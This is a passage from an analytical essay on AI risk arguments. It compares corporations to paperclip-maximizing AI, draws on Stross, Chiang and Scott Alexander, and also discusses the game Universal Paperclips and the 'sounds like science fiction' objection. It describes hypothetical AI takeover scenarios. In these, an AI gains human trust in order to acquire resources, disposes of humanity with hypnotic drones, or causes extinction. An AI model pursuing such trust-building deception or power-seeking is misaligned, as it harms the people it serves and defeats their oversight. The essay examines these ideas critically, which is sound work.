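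Stross also applies instrumental convergence to companies. Whether a company makes beer or sells life insurance, it has to bring in money to avoid going bust or being taken over by a bigger one. Sometimes it makes that money by serving customers, and sometimes by changing the rules in its favour. His largest example is the car industry together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, which he says kill about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

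People keep these maximizers in check through regulation, which Stross credits with seat belts and crumple zones. But industries can capture their regulators, who often come from the companies they oversee, and the law can be far too slow. The European Union's rule on website cookie notices arrived in 2011, but it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. Uber spread around the world for eight years before a European court ruled that it was a taxi service.

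Both writers were continuing an old tradition. In 1848, Marx and Engels borrowed Goethe's sorcerer to describe a bourgeois society that could no longer control the powers it had called up. In a LibraryThing review of the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, a reader similarly described "Autofac" as an indictment of "mindless end-stage capitalism". Stross had also reversed the comparison in his novel *Accelerando*, in which unfriendly AIs descended from trading systems push humanity out of the inner solar system by outcompeting it economically.

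Professional habit may partly explain this. In Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the novelist Cory Doctorow says that his job is to make up parables about present-day technology and society, and that he doesn't predict the future. Writers who work like that will naturally read a story about a future machine as being about the present, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant it as a claim about the machine.

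### Does the comparison refute the danger or illustrate it?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts much of the comparison, describing evolution, markets and superintelligent machines as processes that push hard towards one thing and ignore everything else people value. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

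Alexander objects to treating the likeness as a reason not to worry. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he says, but astronomers don't take that as evidence about whether black holes exist. He also distrusts explaining the worry as projection, because anyone can make up such an explanation. He parodies the approach by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because star scientists like Einstein suck up all their universities' resources. He also points out that the idea didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, Yudkowsky was (Alexander thinks) living in Chicago, and the tech billionaires took an interest later.

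Alexander's first commenter complained that he hadn't answered Chiang's actual claims about AI. Alexander said he would if Chiang made any. The commenter then showed that Chiang had made at least one, which was that we are equally justified in supposing superintelligence might take almost any form. Another reader thought this claim defeats itself, since someone with no idea which form it would take couldn't assume that most forms are safe. A third pointed out that even the harmless mathematician Chiang imagined might want the atoms in your body to build a bigger brain. Others defended Chiang by saying that his subject was capitalism and that he had used Musk's fear only as a way to examine it.

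That defence is fair to most of the essay, though Chiang does say that the fears needn't reflect a real threat. The comparison fails as an argument against the threat, and his point about insight counts against him. If a company full of people who can step back and reconsider still does harm, then the ability to reconsider doesn't prevent harm, and what the company rewards matters more. Many readers loved the essay on MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), but one wrote that an AI that only wanted strawberries could step back, look at its plan to cover the planet and conclude, "Yes, of course. That's a great idea." Another said that people had tried very hard to align companies with the public good through economics, politics and regulation, and had largely failed. That made it more credible to this reader that AI would be hard to align too.

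However, the comparison should reassure worried people a little. Corporations have pursued profit for centuries, some of them ruthlessly, and none has permanently disempowered humanity. They need workers, customers and courts, and they compete with each other and go out of business. Stross says that a typical S&P 500 company lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now. He also admits that corporations, unlike a simple paperclip maximizer, have several aims at once, including whatever their current bosses want.

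Most of these restraints exist because a corporation is made of people. If a corporation tried to make the planet uninhabitable, its own staff would have to carry out the plan, and they would die too. An AI that could run factories and power stations without human help wouldn't face that restraint, and Stross expects regulation to work even worse against "true AIs" that change faster than the law. So corporations are decent evidence that a powerful system can pursue a measure that leaves out much of what people care about, even when everyone involved can see the problem, but they don't help much in predicting whether people could stop a system that didn't need them.

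The two dangers are also connected, because companies are building the AI. One of Alexander's commenters argued that corporations that put money first are the most likely creators of a runaway AI, so making society less like unrestrained capitalism would reduce the risk. If that is right, even people who reject Chiang's diagnosis could use his remedy, which is for companies to stop treating growth as a reason to ignore everything else.

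Chiang later addressed the technical argument directly. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang examined the idea that programs might design better and better versions of themselves without end, and found it less plausible the more he looked at its hidden assumptions. Alexander had asked for this kind of argument. It counts against versions of the scenario in which a modest machine suddenly becomes unstoppable, but not those in which people build very capable AI step by step and hand it more and more of their work.

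### Playing the paperclip maximizer

In October 2017, two months before Chiang's essay, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. The game begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sets a price, pays for marketing and buys machines that make clips automatically, so the AI operates like a small company in the first part of the game.

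To get more computing power, the player has to earn people's trust, partly by solving problems such as cancer and baldness. Once the AI has enough trust, it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and humans disappear from the game. The player then turns the Earth into paperclips, sends self-copying probes into space, and eventually takes apart the AI's own equipment to make the last few clips.

Players aren't told to want trust, computing power or spacecraft for their own sake. They acquire them to make more paperclips, which is an example of instrumental convergence that people can discover for themselves in an afternoon. The game is also a partial reply to the complaint that no intelligent being could care about something so silly, because players do care, at least for a few hours and with nothing at stake. But the rules supply the goal and make every other value irrelevant within the game,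 while players keep their other values outside it. The game therefore isn't evidence about whether a real AI would have such a goal.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

People often dismiss the argument by saying it sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes this easy to say, because its middle part is an invented story about an AI called Sable that causes human extinction. But this isn't a counterargument unless the person saying it explains why sounding like fiction should count against a claim.

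One possible reason is that detailed stories are almost always false. But a general claim can come true in many ways. Suppose there are a hundred different stories about how AI might cause a catastrophe, no two of which could both happen, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Anyone who dismisses each story will be right 999 times out of a thousand, yet the chance that one of them happens is 10%. This example doesn't establish that there are a hundred such stories or that each is that likely.

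Another possible reason is that novelists choose events for excitement rather than likelihood. A novel is therefore worthless as evidence that an event will happen, but appearing in a novel doesn't make the event less likely. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, could have been the plot of a short story ten years before it happened.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against reasoning from fiction, which he called generalizing from fictional evidence. He argued that people who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI tend to treat it as something like a historical case, although its writers made up every event. By the same reasoning, critics can't refute the paperclip scenario by pointing out that it resembles a film, and believers can't support it by citing "With Folded Hands". Williamson's own career illustrates the problem. When he rewrote the story as a novel, nothing about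 robots had changed, but his editor, John W. Campbell, wanted a different ending, so in the novel people defeated the robots with psychic powers.

Stross makes a more useful version of the objection. He tells his audience to treat predictions of runaway AI as a narrative and look for the places where the plot relies on "... and then a miracle happens". He finds enough of them to call the movement behind these predictions "a warmed-over Christian heresy". The religious comparison is no better as evidence than Chiang's economic one, but looking for missing steps is the right way to examine a story offered as a forecast. The paperclip scenario is weakest in explaining how the machine gets so much power and why its goal turns out so badly wrong. Readers can question both explanations whether or not they consider the story science fiction.

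The AI Impacts polls used short written arguments, so they don't measure whether a novel or a game like *Universal Paperclips* changes what people believe about AI. A good story might make the danger easier to imagine, or it might lead people to treat it as entertainment, like other frightening robots in fiction.
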